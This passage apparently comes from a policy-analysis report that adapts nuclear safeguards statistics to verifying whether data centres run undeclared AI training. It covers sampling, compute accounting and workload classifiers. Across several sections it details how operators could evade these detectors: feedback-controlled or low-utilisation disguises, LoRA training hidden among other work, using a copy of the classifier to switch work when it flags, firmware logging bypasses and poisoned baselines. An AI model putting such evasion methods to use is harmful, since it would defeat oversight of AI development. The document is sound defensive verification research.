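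The agency assumes that the cheater knows the plan and chooses the number of items that gives the lowest chance of detection, and it reports that worst case. *Stochastic Approaches for Calculating and Aggregating Detection Probabilities for Nuclear Material Diversion* used simulations to test the assumption that the cheater takes equal amounts from each item, and found that this makes the effectiveness of partial-defect measurements considerably more complicated. A real cheater could also empty some containers and take only part of the material from others.

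A cheater can also take material from more than one stratum. Bevill and colleagues calculate this for an invented but realistic enrichment plant, where inspectors measure 29 of 700 cylinders of depleted uranium, 44 of 500 of enriched uranium and 64 of 600 of natural uranium. In the worst case they find, the chance of detection is 11.2%. The cheater takes almost all the uranium-235 in one enriched cylinder, which is about 80% of a significant quantity, and inspectors have an 8.8% chance of measuring that cylinder. On the published figures, the cheater does best to take the rest in tiny amounts from a couple of hundred depleted cylinders, where the chance of detection is 2.6%. If the cheater had to take everything from one type of cylinder, the chance of detection would be at least about 13%.

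A data centre operator could do the same by running whole training jobs on a few chips and a small share of training on many others. A tester who measured the classifier against each arrangement separately would overestimate the chance of detecting the combination.

### From containers to windows

For a workload classifier, the items are observation windows. The verifier does not need to know how many there are, since a single chip produces over half a million five-second windows in a month. What matters is the fraction of windows that contain training, *u*, and the probability that the classifier flags such a window, *q*. Ignoring false alarms, a random window reveals the training with probability *uq*, and *n* independent windows reveal it with probability

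*P*<sub>D</sub> = 1 − (1 − *uq*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Suppose 10% of the windows contain training, as at the example data centre. If the classifier flags half of those, each randomly chosen window has a 5% chance of revealing the training. The table shows how many windows are needed for each level, and how many would be needed if a disguise reduced *q* to 5%. The percentage in brackets is the highest false-alarm rate per window that keeps the chance of any false alarm across the sample to 5%.

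| Required detection | Classifier flags 50% of training windows | Classifier flags 5% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 windows (1.0%) | 45 windows (0.11%) |
| 50% | 14 windows (0.37%) | 139 windows (0.037%) |
| 90% | 45 windows (0.11%) | 460 windows (0.011%) |

The same 45 windows that give a 90% detection probability without the disguise give only 20% with it. A verifier that had planned for undisguised workloads would believe it was achieving the high detection level when it was achieving only the low one.

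The false-alarm rates come from the same kind of formula. If *f* is the false-alarm rate per window, an honest operator has a (1 − *f*)<sup>45</sup> chance of getting through 45 windows without an alarm. For that chance to be 95%, *f* must be about 0.11%, which is close to the 0.13% chance that the IAEA's three-standard-deviation rule flags an honest item. At a rate of 5% per window, an honest operator would have a 90% chance of at least one alarm in 45 windows.

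Tightening the threshold also reduces the share of training windows that the classifier flags. If moving to a 0.11% false-alarm rate cut that share from a half to a quarter, the verifier would need 91 windows, which would require a false-alarm rate of 0.056%. So the tester has to find the threshold and the number of windows together, using the classifier's measured rates at each threshold. Measuring such low rates also takes a lot of honest data. At a rate of 0.11%, a verifier would expect fewer than one false alarm among the 340 windows that Kimpson used to set the threshold.

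Even Kimpson's monitor, which raises an alarm only when three out of five windows are flagged, raised one in 8.8 hours of declared work on a single chip. That is too little data for a reliable rate, but at that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would produce more than a thousand false alarms an hour. Any plan that puts a sensor on every chip has to combine the sensors' results before anyone investigates.

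Kimpson and colleagues use a more refined method, which controls the false-alarm rate for a whole period of monitoring. They compare each window's score with the scores of 5,000 simulated windows from an honest facility. If *p* is the share of honest windows that score at least as high, the new window gets the value

*e* = 1/(2√*p*).

The method multiplies these values together as the windows come in and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. A window that only 1% of honest windows could match has a value of 5, so five in a row are enough to raise an alarm. A typical honest window has a value below 1 and lowers the product. For independent honest windows, the average value is at most 1, so the chance of the product ever exceeding 1,000 is at most one in 1,000, however long the monitoring lasts. In 2,000 simulated days at honest facilities, the method raised three false alarms, which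 is consistent with that limit.

### When every window fails together

The 460 random windows amount to only 38 minutes of recording, but the calculation holds only if they are independent, which is harder to achieve. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 chips train all the time and the rest never do. A verifier who takes all 45 windows from one randomly chosen chip has at most a 10% chance of detecting the training, because only one chip in ten does any. The windows therefore have to come from many chips and, if the operator trains only at night, from many times of day. The operator must not know in advance which windows the verifier will use.

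Random selection does not help if the classifier fails on every window for the same reason. Let *r* be the probability that the operator has found a disguise that defeats the classifier completely. If the operator has not, the earlier formula applies, so

*P*<sub>D</sub> = (1 − *r*)(1 − (1 − *uq*)<sup>*n*</sup>).

This never exceeds 1 − *r*, however large *n* becomes. With *u* at 10% and *q* at 50%, the verifier needs 45 windows for a 90% detection probability if *r* is zero, 58 if it is 5%, and 88 if it is 9%. If *r* is 10% or more, no number of windows is enough. If *r* is 20%, 45 windows give a 72% chance of detection, and inspecting every other window in the data centre could add at most eight percentage points.

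The simulations by Kimpson and colleagues show that detections in different windows of the same run are not independent. Against their most effective disguise, the detector flagged about 27% of five-minute windows on average. If the 288 windows in a day were independent, it would flag between about 22% and 32% of them in nearly every run. In fact, it flagged nearly all windows in some runs and only 1–7% in others, depending on the rhythm of the training, which stayed the same throughout each run. In 15 of the 200 runs it flagged 2% or less, compared with about 1% expected at an honest facility.

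This slowed detection considerably. If windows were independent and flagged at the average rate, the chance of at least one flag within an hour would be 98%. The researchers' test caught 44% of the runs in an hour and 75% in six hours. These figures are not fully comparable, because the test requires much more evidence than a single flagged window. But 25 of the 200 runs would have escaped it indefinitely, which gives an *r* of 12.5% and a ceiling of 87.5%, just short of the IAEA's high level of 90%. A different detector might have a higher ceiling, but this one cannot reach 90% against that disguise by watching for longer.

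Nuclear instruments can also repeat the same error across many measurements. The agency's standard calculation, as Bevill and colleagues give it, assumes purely random errors, so that missing a removal from one container does not change the chance of missing the next. A badly calibrated scale violates this assumption. If a cheater has removed 2% of the plutonium from every container and the scale reads 2% high, each container appears to hold almost exactly what the operator declared. Inspectors could weigh all 200 containers without detecting the removal. They guard against this by checking the calibration and by sending samples for chemical analysis, which does not depend on the scale.

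A detector failed even more completely in one of Kimpson's experiments. A day of recordings included 188 usable episodes of training hidden among inference, each lasting from five seconds to four minutes. A detector with a complete set of reference recordings caught all 188. Kimpson then fitted the detector only to recordings of text generation, but set its alarm threshold using recordings of both text generation and an idle chip. Because the detector had not been fitted to idle recordings, it gave idle windows high scores, which raised the threshold above the scores of the hidden training. It missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on declared work.

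An ordinary control run would have exposed this fault, but not the corrupted recordings described earlier. The faulty detector flagged 0.17% of the windows of undisguised training, while the working one flagged 100%.

An operator who knows the classifier will look for a disguise that makes *r* as high as possible, whereas the error in a faulty scale is not chosen to help a cheater. This is why *r* is better understood as the verifier's uncertainty about what the operator has found than as a fixed failure rate. A tester can reduce that uncertainty only by trying many different disguises, because more recordings of the same one would not help.

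### Sampling chips for stored evidence

Shavit applies the same kind of sampling to chips, using the stored weight snapshots described earlier instead of a classifier. Inspectors choose chips at random and look for a snapshot from a prohibited training run. Over the whole run, the number of chips they must inspect for a detection probability *p* is

*S* = ln(1 − *p*)/ln(1 − *uv*),

where *u* is the share of chips that took part and *v* is the chance that such a chip has stored a snapshot. In Shavit's example, each chip stores a snapshot every ten days on average, at random times, and inspectors look at the past 30 days. The chance of at least one snapshot is then 1 − e<sup>−3</sup>, or 95%.

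This is the window formula solved for the sample size, with *v* in place of *q*. If 1,000 of the 10,000 chips at the example data centre train for 289 days, *u* is 10% and inspectors need to examine 24 chips during the run, or two to three a month. They can examine fewer chips than windows because a stored snapshot is more likely to reveal the training than a classifier that flags half the training windows.

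The calculation counts any snapshot as incriminating. But under a rule that limits total computation, a snapshot from early in a run may show only a model that was still within the limit. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs that reach twice the limit, and suggests that a verifier can set a lower threshold to catch a run before it crosses the limit.

A cheater could respond by using fewer chips for longer. Each chip would be harder to find, but inspectors would have more time, and in the cases Shavit calculated the detection probability fell by less than 5%. Using more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely. At the example site, if all 10,000 chips trained for a tenth of the time, eight inspections would be enough. Spreading the theft in the plutonium store made each falsified container harder to identify, but a snapshot is just as revealing whether the chip spent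 most of its time on the training run or only a little, so the operator gains nothing by spreading the work thinly.

As with containers, the required sample is a nearly fixed fraction of the stock. Shavit calculates that inspectors would need to examine 771 of 100,000 chips a year, or about 77,200 of ten million, to have a 90% probability of finding a run of about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If the ten million chips were three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would need to examine about 232,000 a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector per year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The estimate is from 2023 and grows in proportion to the world's computing capacity, so it needs regular updating.

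Classifying a window takes much less effort than examining a chip, but it gives weaker evidence. If the operator cannot match a chip's snapshot to a permitted training run, that is close to proof of a violation, so Shavit's formula has no term for false alarms.

The snapshots could also fail together. All chips of one model may run the same firmware, so a state that found a way to disable the logging on one could disable it on all of them. Shavit accepts that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's security features, and relies on inspectors to notice the damage. A chipmaker that colluded with the operator could secretly build a logging bypass into the firmware, which would leave no damage to notice. If there were a 10% chance that the operator had such a method, inspecting every chip would give at most a 90% chance of detection.

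A power classifier does not depend on the firmware, so a verifier could use it alongside the snapshots. If the snapshots had a 10% chance of failing completely and the classifier a 12.5% chance, and these failures were independent, both would fail only 1.25% of the time. But an operator who can subvert the firmware on thousands of chips is probably also better than most at disguising a workload, so the true figure would be higher. The tester would have to let the same team attack both systems at once to find out how much higher.

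## Detecting slow diversion through accounting

Sampling misses a cheater who takes so little at a time that no single item or window looks wrong. To detect this protracted diversion, inspectors add up the material that entered and left a plant over a long period and compare the result with what is still there.

### The material balance

The IAEA calculates the material unaccounted for in one zone of a plant, between two stocktakings, as

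MUF = (*PB* + *X* − *Y*) − *PE*,

where *PB* is the measured stock at the beginning, *X* is everything added, *Y* is everything removed and *PE* is the measured stock at the end. If a zone starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg, ships 980 kg and ends with 514 kg, the books say it should hold 520 kg, and the MUF is 6 kg.

In a store of sealed fuel assemblies, the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other result means that somebody has made a mistake or taken something. A plant that handles liquids or powders almost never gets zero, because each term in the MUF calculation depends on measurements of volume, weight and concentration, all of which have errors. Some material also sticks to the equipment or leaves in waste that is hard to measure. The MUF can even be negative, which means that the plant measured more material than its records show.

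An operator can secretly remove material and leave the loss in the material unaccounted for (MUF), hoping inspectors will attribute it to measurement error. The IAEA calls this "diversion into MUF". The operator doesn't have to falsify any container's contents, so measuring containers at random would not reveal it.

### How large a loss has to be

Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the material unaccounted for (MUF) that measurement errors alone would produce, and assume these errors are normally distributed around zero. If no material has been diverted, the MUF exceeds 1.645*σ* only 5% of the time, so an alarm threshold at that value gives a 5% chance of a false alarm.

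If the plant has lost an amount *L*, the MUF varies around *L* instead. The inspectors miss the loss when the MUF falls below the threshold. For this to happen only 5% of the time, the threshold has to be 1.645*σ* below *L*. Therefore

*L* = 1.645*σ* + 1.645*σ* = 3.29*σ*.

This is the smallest loss that the balance has a 95% chance of detecting with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

For plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel, the IAEA expects an error of about 1% of the material in the balance. At a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, *σ* is 80 kg and the detectable loss is about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities. If somebody took one significant quantity (8 kg), the chance of an alarm would be about 6%, compared with 5% if nobody took anything.

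Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, describes a similar calculation that Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 1990. Miller considered Japan's Rokkasho plant, which was designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Assuming a 1% error and one material balance a year, he put the smallest detectable loss at 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities. He concluded that the IAEA could not meet its detection goals at large reprocessing plants.

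The IAEA knew about the problem and had been using the 3.29*σ* formula to set a relaxed target, the accountancy verification goal, based on what measurements at a given plant could detect. Its 1991 criteria left out the term. Lyman, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, notes that some saw this as a move to stricter standards, but suggests it could also have been a way to hide how poorly accounting performs.

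Lyman also argues that the public now tolerates false alarms at airports and would tolerate more of them in safeguards. But accepting a 20% chance of a false alarm would reduce the detectable loss in the 8-tonne example only from 263 kg to about 199 kg. The agency has instead moved toward fewer false alarms, from a limit of 5% in its 2001 glossary to a typical value of 1% in 2022, which raises the detectable loss to about 318 kg. Halving the measurement error would halve the detectable loss, a much larger improvement than any plausible change in the threshold would bring.

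### Why more frequent balances may not help

The obvious remedy is to close the balance more often. In a month, the example plant handles about 667 kg of plutonium. If the error is still 1%, *σ* is 6.7 kg and the detectable loss is 22 kg, just under three significant quantities. This ignores errors in measuring the stock inside the plant, which can be large. Near-real-time accounting goes further by estimating what is in each tank and pipe while the plant runs. But *A dissolver diversion scenario illustrating the value of process monitoring*, by Frey, Bakel and colleagues, says that even the most optimistic version in use has a low probability of detecting the loss of 8 kg at a plant like Rokkasho.

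Monthly balances help detect a sudden loss. To detect a slow one, inspectors have to add the monthly MUFs together into a cumulative MUF. If the errors are independent from month to month, they partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the twelve-month total is 6.7 × √12, or about 23 kg. The detectable loss over the year is then 76 kg. But a tank that reads 1% wrong in January probably reads 1% wrong in December too. If all the error is systematic in this way, the monthly errors add up to the same 80 kg as before, and the detectable loss is still 263 kg. Real plants have both kinds of error, so their detectable loss is between 76 and 263 kg.

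Adding the months together also makes inspectors slower to detect a sudden loss. The next table compares how well two ways of using the twelve balances detect a loss of 76 kg taken evenly over the year and a loss of 28.5 kg taken in one month. Both have a 5% chance of any false alarm during the year and assume independent errors.

| Test | Chance of detecting the slow loss | Chance of detecting the sudden loss |
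|---|---|---|
| Each month on its own | 43% | 95% |
| The year's total | 95% | 34% |

The monthly test misses more than half of the slow losses because 6.3 kg a month is less than one standard deviation, even though each loss totals more than nine significant quantities. The yearly test can miss a loss concentrated in one month, because the errors accumulated over a year can hide it.

Page's test, named after the statistician E. S. Page, is a compromise that can raise an alarm at any balance. It keeps a running total,

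*S*<sub>*t*</sub> = max(0, *S*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + MUF<sub>*t*</sub> − *k*),

and raises an alarm when *S*<sub>*t*</sub> passes a threshold. The allowance *k* is usually half the monthly loss that the inspectors most want to detect. Resetting the total to zero whenever it would go negative stops a run of low readings from masking a later theft.

The choice of *k* strongly affects whether the test detects a slow loss. Inspectors who worry about a sudden loss of 28 kg might set *k* at 14 kg. If 6.3 kg then goes missing every month, the test adds 6.3 kg to the total and subtracts 14 kg each time, so the total keeps falling back to zero. If *k* is 3 kg, the total grows by about 3 kg a month on average and eventually passes the threshold.

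Inspectors can therefore run two tests, one for slow losses and one for sudden losses, and divide the permitted false alarms between them. This makes each test slightly less sensitive. If the monthly and yearly tests in the table each had a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, the detectable slow loss would rise from 76 to 83 kg and the detectable sudden loss from 28.5 to 30 kg.

*Revisiting Statistical Aspects of Nuclear Material Accounting* compares a single yearly test of the cumulative MUF with more frequent tests, including tests that combine several running totals. It favours deciding as each result arrives, at least where a plant has near-real-time accounting. Some of its tests use a transformed MUF because neighbouring balances are not independent, since the closing stock of one is the opening stock of the next. If inspectors overestimate the stock at the end of March by 5 kg, the MUF is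 5 kg too low in March and 5 kg too high in April, so this error cancels out in the cumulative total.

Annibal (1990) also compared tests of this kind for a reprocessing plant and plotted the chance of an alarm separately for abrupt and protracted losses. Averaging the two would have hidden a test's weakness against one type of loss, which is what a cheater would look for.

None of these tests can distinguish theft from a steady measurement error, because both produce a small excess every month. Inspectors therefore still need the calibration checks described earlier.

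### Missing plutonium at Tokai

Two discrepancies at Tokai, a nuclear complex in Japan, show how this has worked in practice. The first was at a plant that made plutonium fuel. Soon after the plant opened in 1988, powder began collecting in its gloveboxes (sealed cabinets that workers reach into through built-in gloves). By 1994 the MUF had grown to about 69 kg, according to Lyman.

The operator could measure the powder in place, but only with an uncertainty of about 15%. On 69 kg that is more than 10 kg, so even if all the missing plutonium was in the gloveboxes, the measurement could not rule out that somebody had taken a significant quantity. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the gloveboxes open and recover the material, but the operator resisted until an American group made the discrepancy public in 1994. Officials then confirmed that the plutonium had accumulated as dust inside 17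 gloveboxes, according to Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994).

The operator shut the plant down and spent $100 million to remove and clean old gloveboxes and install new ones. In November 1996 it announced that the MUF was below 10 kg. That could still be more than one significant quantity, but by then there was no sign that anyone had taken plutonium. The case took more than two years to resolve after it became public, against a deadline of one month.

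The second discrepancy was at Tokai's reprocessing plant. In January 2003 the Japanese government said that the plant had extracted 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than it should have (The Japan Times, *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short*, 2003). Strictly, this was a shipper-receiver difference, not a MUF, because it compared the shipper's estimate of the plutonium in the spent fuel with the amount the plant had measured.

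Two months later the government cut the figure to 59 kg and blamed a computational error, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). Lyman gives the breakdown:

| Explanation | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| Discarded in liquid waste | 106 kg |
| Decayed into americium | 29 kg |
| Left in the metal casing of the fuel | 12 kg |
| Still unexplained | 59 kg |

He questions how the government could give such exact figures for waste that is so hard to measure. His doubt seems reasonable, because an operator could adjust entries such as waste and discards, which the IAEA calls "MUF tuners", to hide a diversion if nobody verified them. There was some independent checking at Tokai. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reports that the IAEA and Japan agreed in 1996 that the agency would take random samples of the liquid waste.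 The agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, said it remained confident that nobody had diverted any material, and the agency expected the corrected amounts to match its own data.

A leak at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, provides a rare real-world test of whether accounting can detect a slow loss. As Lyman recounts, a broken pipe released about 190 kg of plutonium, or nearly 24 significant quantities, over nine months. The plant's accountants noticed the loss before the safety instruments, several of which had failed, revealed it, but only after eight months, when a difference between shipper and receiver looked too large. In 2001, the operator and European inspectors had described the plant's near-real-time accounting as fully operational. Nobody was trying to hide this loss, so a deliberate diversion might well have gone unnoticed for longer.

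### What the IAEA adds to accounting

The IAEA supplements the balance with seals and cameras. Inspectors can also monitor the process itself. If the liquid in a tank drops by 50 litres and no other tank fills up, something is wrong, even if the monthly balance shows no loss. Frey and colleagues argue for this kind of monitoring at the front end of a reprocessing plant, where workers dissolve the fuel and the shipper's estimates are least certain.

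This is a fair but incomplete answer to Miller's criticism. A 60 kg MUF is much less worrying if cameras have recorded every exit all year. But the cameras don't measure plutonium, and if they fail, inspectors have to establish again how much is there. At a large plant, that estimate is uncertain by many significant quantities. It is also hard to quantify how much the cameras add, so it is hard to say whether accounting and cameras together reach a detection probability of 90% or 50%.

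### A balance for computation

A verifier could turn the compute accounting described earlier into a monthly balance:

unaccounted computation = available capacity − declared work − idle capacity.

This balance and the figures that follow are illustrative and don't come from a published scheme. Available capacity is what the chips could have computed in the month, and declared work is what the operator's listed jobs needed. Idle capacity includes chips that were broken or waiting for customers. If the operator is honest, available capacity minus declared work and idle capacity should vary around zero. Undeclared training raises the result, unless the operator hides it in declared work or idle capacity.

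The example data centre of 10,000 chips can perform about 1.04 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of training in a 30-day month. Suppose the balance has the same 1% error as plutonium reprocessing, so that *σ* is 1.04 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP a month. The 3.29*σ* rule then gives these detectable amounts over twelve months:

| Errors from month to month | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
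| Systematic | 4.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 4.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |

At the smaller site, both figures are below the goal quantity of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Diverting a 10% share would produce a discrepancy of ten standard deviations in the first month, long before day 275, the last day on which an alarm would be useful. The classifier would therefore add little on this route if the balance really were accurate to 1%.

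At 100,000 chips, both figures exceed the goal. The operator can reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP within a year by diverting 0.8% of the site, which is less than the error in a single balance. The chance of detecting this after twelve months is about 87% if the errors are independent and about 20% if they are systematic. The twelfth balance comes too late, because it closes on the day the training ends. If a response takes 14 days, the last useful balance is the eleventh, when the chance of detection is about 85% with independent errors.

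To have a 95% chance of detecting 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP over the full year at the larger site, the balance would need an error of no more than about 0.85% a month if errors were independent, or 0.24% if they were systematic. The second figure is close to the 0.2% that the IAEA expects at uranium enrichment plants, the most accurate type of plant on its list.

Even a 1% systematic error may be far too optimistic for chips, because how much useful computation a chip performs depends on the job. Long conversations may load the memory differently from short ones, and a software update can suddenly change the speed of every job. With a systematic error of 5%, the detectable amount at the 10,000-chip site would be about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, twice the goal quantity.

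An operator could also make room for training without falsifying the list of jobs. If better software lets the site serve the same customers with 5% less computation, the operator can keep reporting the old amount and train with the difference. This can't happen with plutonium, because 950 g of it can't be made to weigh a kilogram. To detect unreported savings, the verifier has to repeat some of the declared jobs with the most efficient software available and compare the computation used. The operator could also hide training by exaggerating the losses from crashed jobs and broken chips, the counterpart of Tokai's liquid waste, unless somebody checked them.

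### Why lost records matter more for chips

At Tokai and Thorp, people could go back and look for the plutonium. They opened gloveboxes, sampled waste tanks and found a broken pipe. Even after a month of poor accounting, they could measure the stock again.

Computation leaves no stock to measure, so a compute balance has no opening or closing inventory, only a record of what the chips did. An error in one month's computation therefore stays in the cumulative total permanently, whereas an error in measuring the closing stock in a plutonium balance cancels out the following month.

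Some of the record can be recovered. If the operator has kept the models and inputs, a trusted site can rerun declared jobs months later to check how much computation they needed. Shavit's stored snapshots might show that a prohibited model was on the chips. But nobody can retake lost readings of how busy the chips were.

At the 10,000-chip site, one month without records could hide the whole goal quantity. At a 100,000-chip site, three days would be enough. It would therefore make sense for the verifier to count the capacity during any gap in the records as unaccounted for until the operator shows otherwise. This is harsh on an honest operator whose sensor breaks, so each site would need spare sensors and copies of the readings that the operator cannot alter.

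### Long tests with very little training

A workload classifier can help detect slow diversion if the verifier adds up its results over months, as inspectors add up the MUF, but systematic errors cause the same difficulty in both cases. Suppose a classifier flags 5% of honest windows and 50% of training windows. If 0.8% of the windows at the 100,000-chip site contain training, the share of flagged windows rises from 5% to 5.36%. In a random sample of a million windows, chance alone would move the share by only about 0.02 percentage points, so the rise would be obvious if the flag rate for honest windows never changed. But a new model or a busy holiday season might easily move that rate by half a percentage point, and sampling more windows would not remove this error.

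A stricter threshold might make slow diversion easier to detect. If the classifier flagged only 0.11% of honest windows and 25% of training windows, diverting about 0.8% of windows to training would nearly triple the share flagged, to 0.31%. Small changes in honest traffic would then matter less, although a new kind of customer job could still triple the rate. To find out whether that happens, a tester would have to run the classifier on honest work for a long time.

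Short recordings can't show any of this, so the tester needs year-long sequences. The 10% cells in the earlier grid call for runs of 289 days or more, but large sites have to be tested at much lower rates. Each sequence below covers 360 days at a site with 100,000 chips, and all except the honest year contain about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of undeclared training.

| Sequence | Pattern of training | Weakness it might expose |
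|---|---|---|
| Honest year | None | False alarms when models, software and customers change |
| Steady | 0.8% of capacity every day | Small excesses that never add up to an alarm |
| Rising | From zero to 1.6% over the year | Regular recalibration that treats the training as normal |
| Monthly bursts | 8% for three days in every thirty | Averaging that dilutes short peaks |
| Early start | 0.8% every day, and during the calibration period before day 1 | A baseline that already includes training |
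| Recurring gaps | The whole site for six hours a month, while the sensors are off | Missing data that the verifier ignores |

The rising sequence matters because verifiers will have to recalibrate. Customers' habits change, and a classifier that used only its original baseline would raise more and more false alarms. But if the verifier updates the baseline every month from recent data, a slow enough increase in training becomes part of the baseline. The verifier could also keep the original baseline and compare new data with both. The early start is harder to counter because both baselines would include the training, as in Kimpson's experiment with corrupted recordings.

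Running every trial for a year would be impractical, so a tester could record one year of operation without diversion and insert recordings of training into copies of that record, at different rates and times. This misses some effects, such as customers' jobs slowing down when training takes memory from them, so the tester should also record shorter periods in which training and customers' jobs actually run together, and check that the classifier scores them similarly to the edited copies. One year from one site may not be typical. For example, a site that served the same two models all year would make false alarms look rarer than they would be elsewhere.

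Within each pattern, the tester should vary the kind of training and its timing, because Kimpson and colleagues showed in simulations that a detector can miss some timing patterns indefinitely. The tester should also run the classifier and the compute balance on the same sequences. Their errors have partly different causes, so a software update might affect one without affecting the other. If the errors of both shifted together whenever customer traffic changed, the balance would add little to the classifier.

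For each sequence, the tester records the day of the first alarm and how much training the operator had completed by then. If the response takes 14 days, an alarm on the steady sequence has to come by about day 346. In the sequence with recurring gaps, the classifier has no data from the training run, so only the gaps themselves can trigger an alarm. Gaps of six hours a month are short enough for an operator to pass off as maintenance.

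## What tests of workload classifiers have measured so far

Researchers have measured how well classifiers separate AI training from inference, and several have tried to fool their own classifiers. Nearly all of this work appeared in 2026. It covers single chips, single servers and simulated data centres, so it doesn't yet give a detection probability for a whole training run at a working site.

### Earlier tests of an easier task

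Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) released recordings of 3,430 labelled jobs from a research cluster and invited others to classify them in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*. Each sample contained about 60 seconds of seven readings from one GPU, including power, temperature and memory use. The best of their own classifiers, a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, identified the correct model architecture out of 26 for 93.02% of the test samples.

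Every labelled job was AI training, so the challenge did not test whether these readings can separate training from inference. Nobody had disguised the jobs. The 93.02% figure is for samples from the middle of each job. On the first minute, the best classifier reached only 83.17%, possibly because different jobs load their data in similar ways.

The test may also have been too easy. A job that ran on several GPUs contributed several recordings with the same label. Tang and colleagues fitted their classifiers to 80% of the recordings and tested them on the rest, but they don't say whether they kept all the recordings of a job on the same side of that split. If they didn't, some test recordings had near-copies among the recordings used for fitting.

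*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports that WAVE, a more recent system, distinguishes families of inference work with 87–93% accuracy. WAVE reads 24 hardware counters through a debugging tool, which makes the work take 13 to 54 times as long. Identifying a model could help a verifier check a declaration, but that slowdown would limit WAVE to spot checks.

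### Training against inference

Rahman and Tajdari tested the distinction a verifier needs. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific computing, rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They used a random forest to classify 30-second windows, and never used windows from the same run for both fitting and testing.

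The classifier labelled 98.2% of windows correctly. It detected 98.9% of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. At that false-positive rate, a chip that did no training would produce about 88 false flags a day. The 98.2% covers both honest and disguised work, because the recordings included 421 disguised runs, and the classifier had usually seen other runs with the same disguise.

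Three other studies, all familiar from earlier sections, used different signals:

| Study | Hardware | Recordings | Signal | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine GPU models, up to eight chips in one server | 1,404 runs, about 117 GPU-hours | Nine built-in counters, once a second | 30 seconds |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings | Current probe, 10 million readings a second | 5 seconds |
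| Kimpson | One H200 | 62 runs, 23.4 hours | Current probe, about 200,000 readings a second | 5 seconds |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data centre | 200 simulated traces per class in each test | Building power, 20 readings a second | 5 minutes |

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier sorted recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on language models it had not seen before. Keeping only one reading in 256 made little difference, so a cheaper instrument might be enough. However, every training recording contained at least one complete optimizer update, the easiest part of training to recognise, and an inspector who records five seconds at random may not capture one.

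In the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the tracker detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five minutes, with a 1% false-alarm rate. A simpler test for a fixed rhythm detected 98% of undisguised runs with a perfectly steady rhythm but only 59% of those whose rhythm drifted slightly, as it does in real training when a chip overheats or a network link slows down.

The evidence on new hardware is encouraging. Rahman and Tajdari fitted their classifier to eight of nine GPU models and tested it on the ninth, then repeated this for each model. Accuracy in this baseline test was always at least 99.4%. But when they fitted the classifier to a single consumer GPU and tested it on a data-centre chip, accuracy was often below 50%, so a verifier would need recordings from several kinds of data-centre chip. All nine models were from Nvidia, and the study did not cover chips from AMD,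 Huawei or Google.

Inference can also resemble training. Rahman and Tajdari measured arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it fetches from memory, in 286 configurations that involved no training. In 101 of them, the intensity fell within the range typical of training. Some of the closest matches came from prompt processing, in which a language model reads the user's text before answering.

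### What happened when researchers hid the training

Rahman and Tajdari ran five rounds of attack and defence, inventing disguises and then refitting the classifier to recognise them. The first classifier, fitted only to undisguised work, was 97.6% accurate on undisguised kinds of work that were new to it. It detected 6% of training that varied the chip's utilisation to look less regular, and none of the training that used a feedback controller to adjust utilisation.

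Once the classifier had seen a disguise, it detected that disguise every time. A cheater is more likely to use a disguise that the verifier has not seen, so the more useful test left out one of the 20 families of disguise and fitted the classifier to the others. Average detection was 92.2%, but five families were below 90%:

| Disguise left out of the fitting | Detected |
|---|---|
| Full-model training mixed with other work, by an evader who had an earlier classifier | 87.4% |
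| Training diluted with inference | 87.3% |
| Utilisation adjusted by a feedback controller | 80.4% |
| Training at low utilisation | 59.1% |
| Training of a small add-on among other work, by an evader who had an earlier classifier | 42.6% |

The add-on method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves most of the model's weights unchanged. In this study, the average accuracy on unseen disguises was 95.2% without the two families in which the evader had a classifier, and 92.2% with them. Gargiulo and Kulp quote 98.2% for unseen disguises, but that is the accuracy on the whole collection.

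In those two families, the evader could examine the previous round's classifier. One tactic was to run a copy of it during training and switch to other work whenever the copy began to flag the workload. Such tactics evaded that classifier up to 94% of the time. Rahman and Tajdari call this access a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer stealing the classifier from a regulator. A verifier facing a rival state should probably treat it as the normal case, because governments do steal such tools and an operator could build a similar classifier from its own recordings.

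They conclude that the defender has the advantage, partly because training needs about three times as much energy per token (a word or piece of a word) as inference. But the verifier can use this difference only if it knows how many tokens the site processed. Otherwise, high energy use could mean that the site had more customers.

Their measurements with a second sensor may be more useful. On one desktop computer, they compared the GPU's own power readings with those of a meter at the wall socket. During ordinary AI and scientific work, the wall reading was 68–80 watts higher than the GPU's. With four of the disguise families it was 180–230 watts higher, because the disguises kept the main processor busy. A classifier that read only the GPU's counters would have missed this difference.

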